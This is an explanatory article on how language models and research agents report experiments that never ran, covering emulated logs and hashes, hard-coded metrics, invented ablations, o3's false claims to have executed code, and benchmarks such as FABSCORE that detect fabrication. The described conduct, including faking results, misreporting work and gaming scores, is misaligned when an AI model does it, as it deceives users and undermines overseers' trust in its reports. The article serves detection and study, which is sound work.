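# Fabricated experimental results from language models: how an emulated run produces plausible logs, hashes and statistics, and how to detect it

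## What an emulated run is and when a result counts as evidence

People ask large language models, which are programs that continue text, to carry out experiments and return a results package containing the report, code, logs, data files and statistics. A run is one execution of an experiment's code on a machine, together with the outputs it leaves behind. A model can write the whole package without any run taking place, and the text it then presents as a run's output is an emulated run. Research agents, which are language models with tools for planning experiments, executing code and writing up the results, can also fail in other ways. Their code can execute but have the answer written into it in advance, and their reports can give numbers that contradict their own files. Whoever receives the package has to judge whether the experiment took place and whether it produced the reported numbers.

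In a constructed example, a researcher asks a model to compare two recipes for training a language model with 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model reports that it trained with each recipe five times, using a different seed each time, on 200 million tokens (word fragments) per run and one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. It also reports that it tested every trained model on the same 150 items. The reported mean accuracy is 0.850 for recipe A and 0.813 for recipe B, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.012 and 0.015, and the reported significance test is "t(8) = 2.91, p = 0.003". The log shows 4 minutes per run, and a results file comes with its SHA-256 hash.

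### How a model writes, and how anything gets executed

A language model generates its whole reply one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. This loop does not include executing a program. The model writes a line of a training log, with its step number and error rate, the same way it writes any other text. Its training text contained many logs, and the line is a likely way for one to continue.

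Separate software, called the harness, has to do that. The model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The harness executes the command on a real machine and inserts the output into the text, and the model continues from there. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairings of harness and model on 100 research tasks. They describe the same division of labour: the harness supplies the tool loop, the file system and the code execution, and the model drives it. A harness can also keep its own record of the commands it executed and the outputs it returned. This execution record is worth asking for because the harness writes it, whereas the model writes the report.

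When a model has no harness that can execute code, any code output it reports is emulated. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from a free chat service that gave its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, no tools. One user pasted in a table and asked for correlations with significance tests. The model wrote a script that called a statistics library, then supplied coefficients and p-values as the script's output. Another user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The supposed output gave two combinations that add up to 389, but one included a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the list. A third user asked repeatedly for the contents of a log file whose path was only a placeholder in the model's sample code. The model first explained this but later invented the contents.

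Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and many assistants can now execute code. But an assistant's access to a code tool does not prove that it used the tool to produce a given number.

### What logs, seeds, hashes and p-values are for

A log is the text a program writes as it runs, often a line per step with a time, some measurements and any error messages. People keep logs to work out later what happened and when. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of research agents that uses logs this way. Each agent submits a paper, its code and its execution logs, and the numbers in the paper must trace to entries in the logs.

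A model's parameters start at random values, and the order of its training text is usually random too. A computer calculates these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence every time. Five seeds mean five repetitions that differ only in their random numbers, and the spread among the results indicates how large a gap between two recipes chance alone could produce. A recorded seed also lets somebody else repeat a run closely, but seeds often aren't released. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reports that 38% of systems release seeds and traces (step-by-step records), while 83% release code. The survey calls independent re-execution impossible in principle without seeds and traces. That seems too strong for a comparison like the one in the example, where fresh seeds should give similar averages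 if the effect is real.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from the exact contents of a file. The SHA-256 procedure returns 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. If the recipient hashes the file they received and gets the value the sender quoted, they have the same file the sender hashed.

The t statistic divides the difference between the two mean accuracies by an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one set of seeds to another. The 8 in brackets is the number of degrees of freedom, here ten runs minus two means. The p-value is the probability of a t at least that far from zero if the recipes were equally good, so a small p-value makes luck a poor explanation for the difference. The p-value is meaningless if the accuracies in the table did not come from actual runs.

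### The dependence principle

An output is evidence of an event only if a different outcome would have produced a different output. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because it would have been lower on a colder day. A number painted on the glass would be the same at any temperature, so it isn't evidence even when it happens to be right.

Probability theory gives the same principle an exact form. Take the claim that recipe A is better than recipe B, and let the record be everything in the package:

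odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if A is better) ÷ P(record if A is not better)

If the model would have written 0.850 and 0.813 whichever recipe was better, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Adding decimal places or a longer log makes no difference unless those details depend on what happened in a run.

A model trained on a lot of text about training recipes may guess the winner correctly, so the ratio for an emulated table can lie somewhat above 1. The result is still only an informed guess, and the five seeds and the p-value add no evidence to it. A correct value does not prove that the code was run, either. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model can often give the right output for a few lines of textbook Python without running them.

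The tone of the writing also doesn't help distinguish invented claims from measured results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which the model Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but also invented three claims about how the study worked, stating them as confidently as the measured numbers. The user caught the invented claims by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source documents.

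In a sound experiment, each step depends on the one before it. The quality of the recipes determines what the runs output, the program saves that output to files, and the report takes its numbers from the files. If any of these links is broken, the reported number no longer depends on what it is supposed to measure. The emulated run, the simulated component and the misreported run differ in which link is broken, and any of them could have produced the package in the example.

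### Emulated runs, simulated components and misreported runs

In an emulated run, neither recipe was trained, and the model made up the accuracies, the log and the contents of the results file. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, confirmed ten emulated runs while testing models on 436 calculation problems. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a family of models adapted to climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none in the strongest models, but they scanned only for telltale wording and could have missed emulated runs that were worded differently. Models with access to tools can still fabricate results. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures in coding agents, includes an agent that caused a crash and then produced a false history of changes to the code.

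A simulated component is harder to see because code does execute, but somebody, usually the agent, wrote the outcome into it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, compared AI-written papers with their code and found one that reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for its method, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script actually set a base rate of 0.85 and added random noise. Such a script leaves a genuine log, its seeds change the numbers, and a hash of its output file is valid. An execution record would confirm that the script ran, but a far worse method evaluated by the same script would also have scored about 0.85.

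Fei and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case. The task was to search for a variant of a quantum error-correcting code with the lowest error rate. The submitted program returned a stored answer by default and ran the actual search only if a switch was turned on, which it wasn't during grading. The stored answer may well have come from a real search in an earlier session, but it was worthless as evidence from the graded run because it was, in their words, "causally disconnected from any computation performed at scoring time".

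In a misreported run, the experiment was run, but the report describes it incorrectly. One AI-written paper that Chen and colleagues examined reports an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file shows 2.2. The wrong number may be a real one taken from another experiment, or a standard deviation reported as a mean. In the sample that Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled by hand in *Beyond fabrication*, such misattributed numbers were more common than numbers with no source. Sometimes the report misdescribes the method. Ran and colleagues gave models a pollution-dispersal problem that required one published set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 computed its answer with a different set but stated that it had used the required one.

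A reader can often correct a misreported run, since the right number may still be in the files, but an emulated run has no right number to recover because no experiment took place.

### Simulations, bugs and fraud on request

Plenty of sound research uses simulation, but the report has to attribute each result to the quantity it depends on. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) tests an agent for automated laboratories on a simulated instrument that returns synthesized measurements. The instrument enforces the real device's rules about who may control it and the order in which jobs run, so an agent that mishandles these rules can fail. The test therefore provides evidence about the agent's conduct in a laboratory, but not about any material. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents, states which conclusion each level of simulation can support. Its lowest level uses a substitute agent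 and can show only that the test environment is internally consistent.

Synthetic data is also legitimate when the report declares it where readers will look. Another paper in the *FABSCORE* collection claimed improvements under a heading about real datasets. Its code contained the scores as a hard-coded list, with a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration. Someone who read only the paper would not have seen that comment. The same problem can arise even when an agent discloses everything it does. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-data agent that lost access to one high-resolution model configuration, substituted another and logged the change. The log was correct, but the substitution changed the set of simulations under analysis and therefore what the result meant.

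An experiment that could only come out one way is not evidence for its conclusion, even if the report declares everything that was done. In the study by Fei and colleagues, an agent set out to show that a combination of three research topics was an emerging field. It would have given up the hypothesis only if more than half of the papers already combined all three topics and formed a mature discipline. The run was real and reproducible, but the agent's narrow search terms had put that threshold out of reach from the start. By the agent's own count, about 0.67% of the papers combined all three.

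Unlike a simulated component, code with an honest bug attempts the measurement. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins but left out the weighting by land area without saying so. Its values were wrong, though within a few per cent of the reference, and they still depended on the data. Other bugs break that dependence even though nobody has written in a result. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports that, in 65.5 hours of trials before the main study, two agents exposed more than a dozen defects in which a success signal referred to the wrong object. In one, a simulation exited normally after a fatal input error. The investigators then required success to be judged from the file or other product a job leaves behind.

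When a user asks a model to fabricate results, the user knows that no experiment took place, and the paper misleads its later readers instead. Semafor, relaying a report in *Nature*, described a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from curiosity to blatant academic fraud. xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually objected. To a later reader, the fabricated results may look the same as those from an emulated run that nobody asked for. The same checks apply to both, but they cannot show whether the user asked for the fabrication.

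### What authors mean by "fabrication"

The literature calls much of this "fabrication", but papers define the word differently. Chen and colleagues apply it to any mismatch between a paper and its code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. Their categories of data, experiment and result fabrication include some coding bugs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reserve the word for numbers that no run ever produced. They do not infer fabrication from a number's absence from the files, since an agent may have computed the value without saving it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* uses "fabrication" for forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log, and calls an unsupported claim to have done something "deception". *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses the word for agents that make a software test pass when no legitimate installation could pass it.

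Whether a paper counts as fabricated can depend on the definition. A metric computed with an honest coding error can be a fabrication under the *FABSCORE* definition but not under the narrower one. The definition also affects how people read headline figures. Lee and colleagues found that 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed their integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues object to commentary that describes such failures as invented results, because a failed check shows that something was wrong with a paper, but not whether the agent made up a number or copied a real one from the wrong run.

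## How a model comes to report a run that did not happen

When a user asks for a program's output, a model that cannot execute code will often invent it. Models with working tools can also claim to have executed code that they never sent to the harness, substitute invented data for a file that failed to load, or add an experiment to a paper after the experimental work has ended. The causes only partly overlap, so a remedy for one case may do little for another.

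### Output as the likeliest next text

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jonas Degrave told it to act as a Linux terminal, a window where people type commands and read the computer's output. Willison (2022) called the responses surprisingly realistic. By the end, ChatGPT was supplying replies from an imaginary web service. Degrave also entered a very inefficient program for finding the first ten prime numbers, which took about 30 seconds on his own machine. ChatGPT gave the correct list in about 10 seconds, probably because the first ten primes appear in many texts.

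Other people who tried the trick found it less reliable. On 4 December one user stored the letters A, X, T and H in four files called a, b, c and d, then asked for the contents in a different order. The reply included B, C and D, which were in none of the files but look like the file names in capitals. In the same session ChatGPT reported that a list of the programs in a folder had 179 lines and 1,378 words. The list has one name per line, so the two counts should have been the same.

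Besides logs, training text contains many terminal sessions, tutorials and notebooks that show code with its output underneath. Output nearly always follows a command there, and a sentence such as "I have not run this" hardly ever does. A model gets the format right because it is the same in thousands of examples, but the values depend on a particular machine and its files.

Some developers now deliberately train models on execution records. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its training text included line-by-line records of Python programs executing, drawn from more than 120 million functions. *CWM* (2025) reports that, in tests on short functions, over 96% of the individual steps the model predicted matched the real ones exactly. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes similar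 training, and the reason it gives is that real runs can take hours while a prediction takes far less time. A model that predicts execution well can also write a more convincing emulated run.

### How far prediction can stand in for execution

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models predict, without tools, what a program will do. It used 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. In each case, the models had to predict the final output on a shorter input and a longer one, as well as the values of certain variables at two points in the longer run, one partway through a loop and one just after it. In one program, the loop ran 5 times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one.

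The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model and setting | Final output, shorter input | Final output, longer input | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
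| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model can give the correct output of a short deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, without running it. It can work through the loop step by step, as a person would on paper, or recognise a familiar algorithm and recall what it does. Longer executions give the model more chances to make a mistake, which then carries into later values. Across 2,397 comparisons on identical Python code, moving to the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. The researchers do not attribute this to length alone, because the longer inputs also changed the numbers and the path taken through the program.

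The path a program takes through its code seems to affect accuracy in its own right. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that accuracy across 14 models generally fell as a program made more decisions between branches, although Gemini 3 Pro's did not. Familiarity with the language's rules matters too. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether open-source models could predict if a program would fail, given its code and a formal statement of the language's rules. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules differed from the usual ones, which suggests that the models had been relying on patterns from training.

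A log is a list of intermediate values, so the two right-hand columns of the table are the relevant ones for someone reading a log. The best setting got these values right about two times in three, on programs that are mostly much smaller than a training script. On a real library routine for network problems, that setting solved 6 of 120 tasks and the other six settings solved none.

Random numbers add a further difficulty. Take a toy generator that multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16:

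next number = (5 × current number + 3) mod 16

Seed 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11, and seed 9 gives 0, 3, 2, 13. A model can do that arithmetic in its reasoning. Python's standard generator, however, keeps 624 32-bit numbers and mixes them to produce its output. A model may have memorised the first few values for a popular seed such as 42, since many tutorials print them. For an arbitrary seed, it would have to carry out the whole calculation without error, and in practice it guesses. A statistical test can detect biases in these guesses. The benchmark excluded programs whose output varied between executions, so its scores don't measure how well models predict random output.

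In a training run, the seed fixes the starting values of a billion parameters and every step changes them, so the error rate at step 400 depends on all the changes so far. A language model that writes the log without running the training has none of those parameters. It can produce a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, as such curves usually do, but it can get the fourth decimal place right only by luck.

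A headline score is much easier to guess. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 497,056 logged executions of machine-learning scripts to predict what a new script would print. Another language model judged that its predictions matched the real terminal output for 77.9% of 1,700 new scripts, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tried. The trained model predicted the validation score, the accuracy a script reports on data kept out of training, to within 5% of the real value 78.1% of the time. A baseline that used only earlier results on the same task did so 55.2% of the time.

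So a model can produce a believable score while knowing very little about the script. A 5% margin is also wide for comparing recipes. If recipe A actually scored 0.850, a prediction of 0.813 would count as correct, but that difference is the entire claim in the example. Guessing also gets harder when the experiment is new. On three tasks missing from its training, the small model matched the output only 53.3% of the time.

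Fresh code often fails. In the logs that Ko and colleagues collected, 52.3% of the scripts in the training set crashed and 7.0% timed out. Tutorials mostly show code that worked, so an emulated run is probably more likely than a real one to succeed on the first attempt. Ko and colleagues use their system's output as a prediction to choose which scripts to execute, and they take the final scores from real runs.

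### Claims to have run code

OpenAI designed its o3 model to use tools, and the system card for o3 and o4-mini describes both models calling Python or searching the web while reasoning. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no code tool and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. Transluce's researchers talked to the model and had another language model converse with it, then searched the transcripts for false claims about actions.

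Investigators found that o3 repeatedly claimed to have run Python code. In one conversation, it claimed to have done the work on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number it claimed to have tested. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error. The investigators were trying to draw out such claims, so their transcripts do not show how often o3 makes them in ordinary use.

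Transluce proposed several causes. A model that learned to work with a code tool may act as if it has one when the tool is absent. Training that rewards correct final answers may also give a model no credit for admitting that it cannot do something. A third possible cause is specific to reasoning models. The service discarded the model's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had arrived at a number, the model no longer had access to that reasoning. This would better explain why the model's stories grew more elaborate under questioning than why it made the first false claim. Transluce saw the behaviour more in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which fits the second and third causes, but Transluce's researchers worked outside OpenAI and could not test any of the causes by changing the training.

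### When the run fails

Suppose the agent comparing the two recipes tries to load the 150 test items and the file is missing. It adds a fallback to the script that generates 150 artificial items when the file cannot be found. Programmers often use such stand-in data, usually called mock data, to check that code works before the real data arrives. The script now finishes without an error and writes an accuracy to the results file, and a later step copies that accuracy into the report. If no step removes the fallback or mentions it, the package contains a simulated component, even though each step was a reasonable response to the one before. A hard-coded metric can get in the same way, as a placeholder that nobody replaced.

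There is some evidence that models cheat on tasks they cannot complete honestly. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a test in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Cheating on a test differs from inventing a measurement, but an agent with a missing dataset is in a similar position if it is told to produce a result and given no way to report that it has none.

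*This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad*, a complaint posted on Google's developer forum in August 2026, describes an agent that reported simulated work as real. The user was searching survey data for shipwrecks and had written a rule against simulated data. When the user asked how much of a progress report was real, the agent replied that several jobs had been scripts that waited on a timer and printed progress messages. It estimated that about 95% of the reported work was simulated. The user then started a second session to clean up. By its own account, the agent in that session reported the job as running even though it could not find the address to send the job to.

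Nobody has verified either account. The agent also wrote a root-cause analysis that cited a "happy path" bias and a failure to check whether the job had started. A model writes its explanation of a fabrication the same way it wrote the fabrication, so the analysis may be no more reliable than the progress messages.

### When a reviewer asks for more

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of fabrication during revision. The system it describes starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, tests it, and writes a new paper. The work happens in separate phases. A coding agent writes scripts but may not execute them, and the surrounding software runs each script mechanically. A writing agent then drafts the paper from summaries of the results, gets comments from an AI reviewer, and revises.

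One reviewer complained of too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. The writing agent often responded to such comments by inventing ablations, and the review score went up. The experiments were over by this stage, and the workflow has no step that sends a reviewer's request back to the phase in which scripts run, so the agent could add text to the paper but had no way to produce new results.

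The developers first explicitly told the writing agent not to invent data or results if the feedback called for a new experiment or for an analysis it could not carry out with the information provided. The agent still tended to fabricate unless it also had enough correct information about the experiments. The developers then gave it the results in a structured, readable form, with a detailed description of each setting and its outcome. This helped more, though Miyai and colleagues give no before-and-after counts to show how much.

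Neither measure stopped the fabrication. When the developers compared the finished papers with the code and results, they found that at least two of the three papers they released included auxiliary experiments that nobody had run. These tended to be ablations and analyses, which a reader who checks only the headline comparison would miss. The main results were less affected.

Review scores did not help identify the sound papers. For one of the three topics, the developers selected a paper with a score of 6 over versions with 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring versions contained more invented numbers and claims. The AI reviewers read only the manuscripts, not the result files, so a made-up ablation made a paper look more thorough.

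### Weighing the causes

Imitation of text is enough to explain the cases without tools. ChatGPT in 2022 could produce its imaginary computer because it had learned what terminal output looks like. Imitation explains less about o3. If it were the whole cause, more training as an assistant should not have made false claims of having run something more common, yet Transluce found more of them in the newer reasoning models.

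Training that rewards work that looks finished would explain that difference. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Halstead and Westover consider a user who asks a model to follow a set procedure in its reasoning, such as trying possible factors of a number one after another. If the grader sees the answer but not the reasoning, it cannot check whether the model followed the procedure. Other things being equal, it will score a false claim to have followed the procedure above an admission that the model did not. The false claim can lower the score if the answer is wrong, so it earns the most reward when the answer is likely to be right anyway. When Halstead and Westover added a comment to the code stating that the number was prime, o3-mini made the false claim more often.

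That result fits the reward explanation well, although it concerns a model's description of its reasoning, not a program it claimed to have run. The Decoder reports a related finding from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that o3 tried to manipulate its score in about 1–2% of test cases. But manipulating a score, for example by rewriting a test, is different from inventing a log, and the two behaviours may not have the same cause.

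The rising review scores in Jr. AI Scientist show what a system would learn if someone trained it on reviews of that kind. They are not direct evidence for this explanation, because the writing agent was a commercial coding agent and had invented the ablations before the score came.

Loss of context has more direct support. Over a long session, a harness may shorten or drop earlier parts of the model's context. The remaining text might mention that five runs took place but omit their results. Giving the writing agent fuller results came close to testing this cause, and it reduced fabrication. The reward explanation would also predict some improvement, since an agent with real ablations to report has less need to invent any. But if missing information were the only cause, the ban should have worked on its own, because an agent without the results could have left the experiment out.

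The false claim survives because the agent checks its own work poorly. An agent that is missing a file can still check whether its data is real before it finishes the report. In the forum user's second session, the agent reportedly took an empty response with no error code as proof that the job had begun. Lee and colleagues also found self-checking failures in the agents they tested. Better checking would catch many emulated runs and simulated components before anyone received them, but when the same model does the checking, its report of the check is also just a claim unless the harness recorded it.

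Users can do more about missing information than about the other three explanations. They can easily supply complete result files and give the agent an acceptable way to report that an experiment did not run, but they cannot change the rewards used in the model's training.

### Whether it counts as deception

People disagree about what to call this. In his blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Zvi complains that the model "just says things", many of them untrue. A common definition of lying is stating something one believes to be false in the hope that the listener will accept it. In its research on lie detection, Anthropic uses only the first half of that definition, statements that a model believes to be false.

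The argument against calling it lying starts from false claims that nobody would believe. Users have reported o3 claiming to have spent a weekend reading a document it had received moments before. The model gains nothing if a reader believes this, but it is the sort of thing a person would say after doing the same task. On this view, the model is improvising the part of a human researcher, and a claim to have run code on a laptop comes from the same habit.

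The opposing view is that the improvised claims are repeatedly ones a grader would reward. A false claim to have tested a number makes an answer look more reliable, so training could have strengthened such claims. The invented weekend might then be a harmless by-product of a tendency that does harm elsewhere. Both explanations fit most of the same transcripts, because a transcript shows what the model claimed but usually not what information it was using.

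A model's readable reasoning sometimes provides better evidence, by showing that the model had the truth available and stated something else. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a request to o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, for a brownie recipe with online references. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that it could not open web addresses, and went ahead without telling the user. The equivalent for an emulated run would be a model noting in its reasoning that it has no code tool, then claiming in its reply that the code ran. The absence of such a passage proves little, since the written reasoning may not contain everything that influenced the answer.

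A second approach is to ask the same question with and without pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing is at stake. It reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models lied when pressed. A tester could adapt this method by asking in a neutral conversation whether the model can execute code, then asking for results under a deadline in a second conversation. If the model answers no in the first and reports a run in the second, it has contradicted itself. If it wrongly claims in both that it can execute code, it is more likely to be mistaken about its tools.

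A model's confession that it simulated work is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that tends to agree with its user might confess to simulating work it had really done. The forum user got a detailed list of simulated jobs by asking how much of the report was simulated, so the list would need the same checking as the original report.

In a background page from late 2025 on evaluations of AI models, NIST judges a model's solution by whether it violated the evaluator's intent, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure. NIST sets aside whether the model understood that the solution broke the rules, and it treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate problem.

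The recipient of a results package can also set aside whether the model meant to deceive. If nobody trained recipe A, the figure of 0.850 is no better as evidence if the model was confused than if it was lying. Intent matters more to someone deciding whether to keep using the agent. Fuller information may be enough to correct a confused model. A model that conceals what it did might also alter any log it can write to, so its user needs an execution record stored where the model cannot edit it.

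## How often research agents report results they did not obtain

To judge how likely it is that a results package is fabricated, a reader needs a starting estimate of how often research agents report results they did not obtain. Published figures range from no cases in two closely studied projects to 114 failures among 135 papers. The investigators examined different systems and counted different things, so a percentage means little without its definition.

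### The 80% figure

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents often produced fabricated or invalid results, for example in 80% of cases. That figure comes from ten tasks, all done by one agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, its reported results were based on synthesized or placeholder data. The team had collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences, but it tested the experimental stage on only these ten, which it picked by hand as suitable. Even if the ten had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around 80% would run from about 44% to 97%.

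Two language models judged the papers, with access to the agent's code and execution logs. To validate the models' scores, the team had ten human experts score papers. The models' scores differed from the experts' by about as much as the experts' scores differed from one another. That comparison covered ratings such as clarity and soundness, so it doesn't confirm the count of eight. The experts spotted some invented results from the text alone. One objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

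The team also read the agent's logs and found that when a script crashed or software was missing, the agent tended to generate synthetic results and carry on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate them. Most of the eight therefore look like simulated components, produced by code, rather than emulated runs.

A second analysis used the same ten tasks to compare the team's own system, MLR-Agent, with AI Scientist v2, an earlier system for writing workshop papers. Two models flagged suspected problems. Human annotators checked the evidence for each flagged problem but did not look for others, so they could remove false alarms but not add cases the models had missed. Both systems produced faked results in more than half of the tasks, and AI Scientist v2 did so in almost every paper. All the models that did the research in these tests date from the first half of 2025.

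### Checking each number against the code

Hui Chen, the first author of *MLR-Bench*, also led the work on *FABSCORE*, which examines single numbers instead of whole tasks. Chen and colleagues give a coding agent a paper and its code, and the agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, plus every figure, as a separate claim.
2. It reads the code, data and stored logs without running anything, and settles the claims it can. A finished image does not verify a figure, since the agent must also find the data behind the plot.
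3. It executes the code for claims that reading could not settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

A claim can receive one of six verdicts: verified, data fabrication, experiment fabrication, result fabrication, no code files or insufficient evidence. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.850 for recipe A. If the script tested the model on mock items instead of the 150 real ones, the verdict is data fabrication. If the script set the accuracy instead of measuring it, the verdict is experiment fabrication. If the script was sound but its output file contains 0.830, or if 0.850 came from a different run, the verdict is result fabrication. A claim with several faults gets the label for the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result.

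The team applied this to 6,978 claims in 144 papers. The agent verified 50.0% of the claims, could not settle 28.8% and judged 21.2% fabricated. The papers came from three AI research systems and a conference. AI Scientist (2024) edits existing code, while MLR-Agent writes its own. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, though people could contribute. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, which wrote 166 papers in 417 hours without human help.

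| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified (%) | Not settled (%) | Fabricated (%) | Papers with a fabricated claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 43.3 |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8 | 68.5 | 11.7 | 59.3 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 53.6 | 81.5 |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

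The 11.7% fabrication rate for accepted conference papers makes them look better than they should, because the agent left more than two-thirds of their claims unsettled. Among the claims it settled, it judged 37% fabricated, compared with 64% for the rejected papers.

The unsettled claims could include fabrications. If a model made up a table and supplied no code for it, the verdict would be "no code files", which does not count as fabrication. A thoroughly emulated run could therefore leave the headline rate unchanged, even though a simulated component would raise it. Some honest results are also unsettled because the agent could not repeat experiments that take very long to run.

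### How much of the 21.2% was invented

*FABSCORE* counts mistakes as fabrication, so the systems did not invent all of the 21.2%. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the fabricated claims by cause. Of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 44.6% came from simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment. Another 24.0% came from a wrong formula or a wrongly implemented metric, 18.8% from code that differed from the paper's description in its method or order of steps, and 3.5% from other bugs. Of the 99 data fabrications, 64.6% involved mock data in place of real data.

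A reader who wants to know how many numbers the systems made up can count only the simulated values, hard-coded values and mock data:

(0.446 × 1,174 + 0.646 × 99) ÷ 6,978 ≈ 588 ÷ 6,978 ≈ 8.4%

The 206 result fabrications make up about another 3% of all claims. In most of them, the value in the paper conflicted with the stored logs, so they are misreported runs. The remaining 10% or so are largely mismatches and errors in code that did attempt the experiment. These can make a result just as wrong, but they don't suggest that anyone invented it.

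These figures also depend on how well the coding agent detects problems. Six AI researchers checked its findings on 30 of the papers, with two researchers reviewing each finding. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code had reported, a precision of 98.6%. When the team used OpenAI's Codex instead, the researchers confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. Codex's most common error was to report fabrication where the researchers saw too little evidence to decide. The team chose Claude Code for the full study because false accusations are harmful.

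Nobody searched the 30 papers for fabrications that both agents had missed, so the team did not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that a detector finds. If the papers contained at least the 270 fabrications that experts confirmed for Codex, Claude Code's 142 would put its recall at 53% at most. The two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently, which would make this comparison rough. Even so, the 21.2% is probably too low under the broad definition of fabrication it is based on.

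Claude Code also sometimes stopped too early. In 18 of the confirmed cases, it noticed that a number conflicted with a log and reported result fabrication, but the experts traced the problem to the experimental code. Some of the 206 misreported results may therefore be simulated components, which would raise the 8.4% slightly.

### What reviewers of the same papers noticed

Chen and colleagues compared their method's findings with the reviews that AI systems had already written of the Agents4Science papers for the conference. Their method found 1,027 fabricated claims in the 38 papers with fabrications, and the reviews raised concerns about 142 of them, or 13.8%. The reviews caught about half of the data fabrications and a third of the result fabrications, but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, which were by far the most common.

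The reviewers worked mainly from the text. Of the 49 reviews that caught a problem, 63.3% found it through a contradiction within the paper and 4.1% by comparing the paper with its code. If a script draws random accuracies around 0.85, the resulting table, plot and abstract all agree, so a favourable review based on the text is poor evidence that the experiment took place.

Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers to review FARS papers and gave them the code, logs and raw output for each one. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they covered (27.9%), while *FABSCORE* found a fabricated claim in 3 of 30 (10%). But the reviewers were looking for more kinds of fault, including citations that do not exist, exaggerated novelty, mathematical errors and poorly designed experiments.

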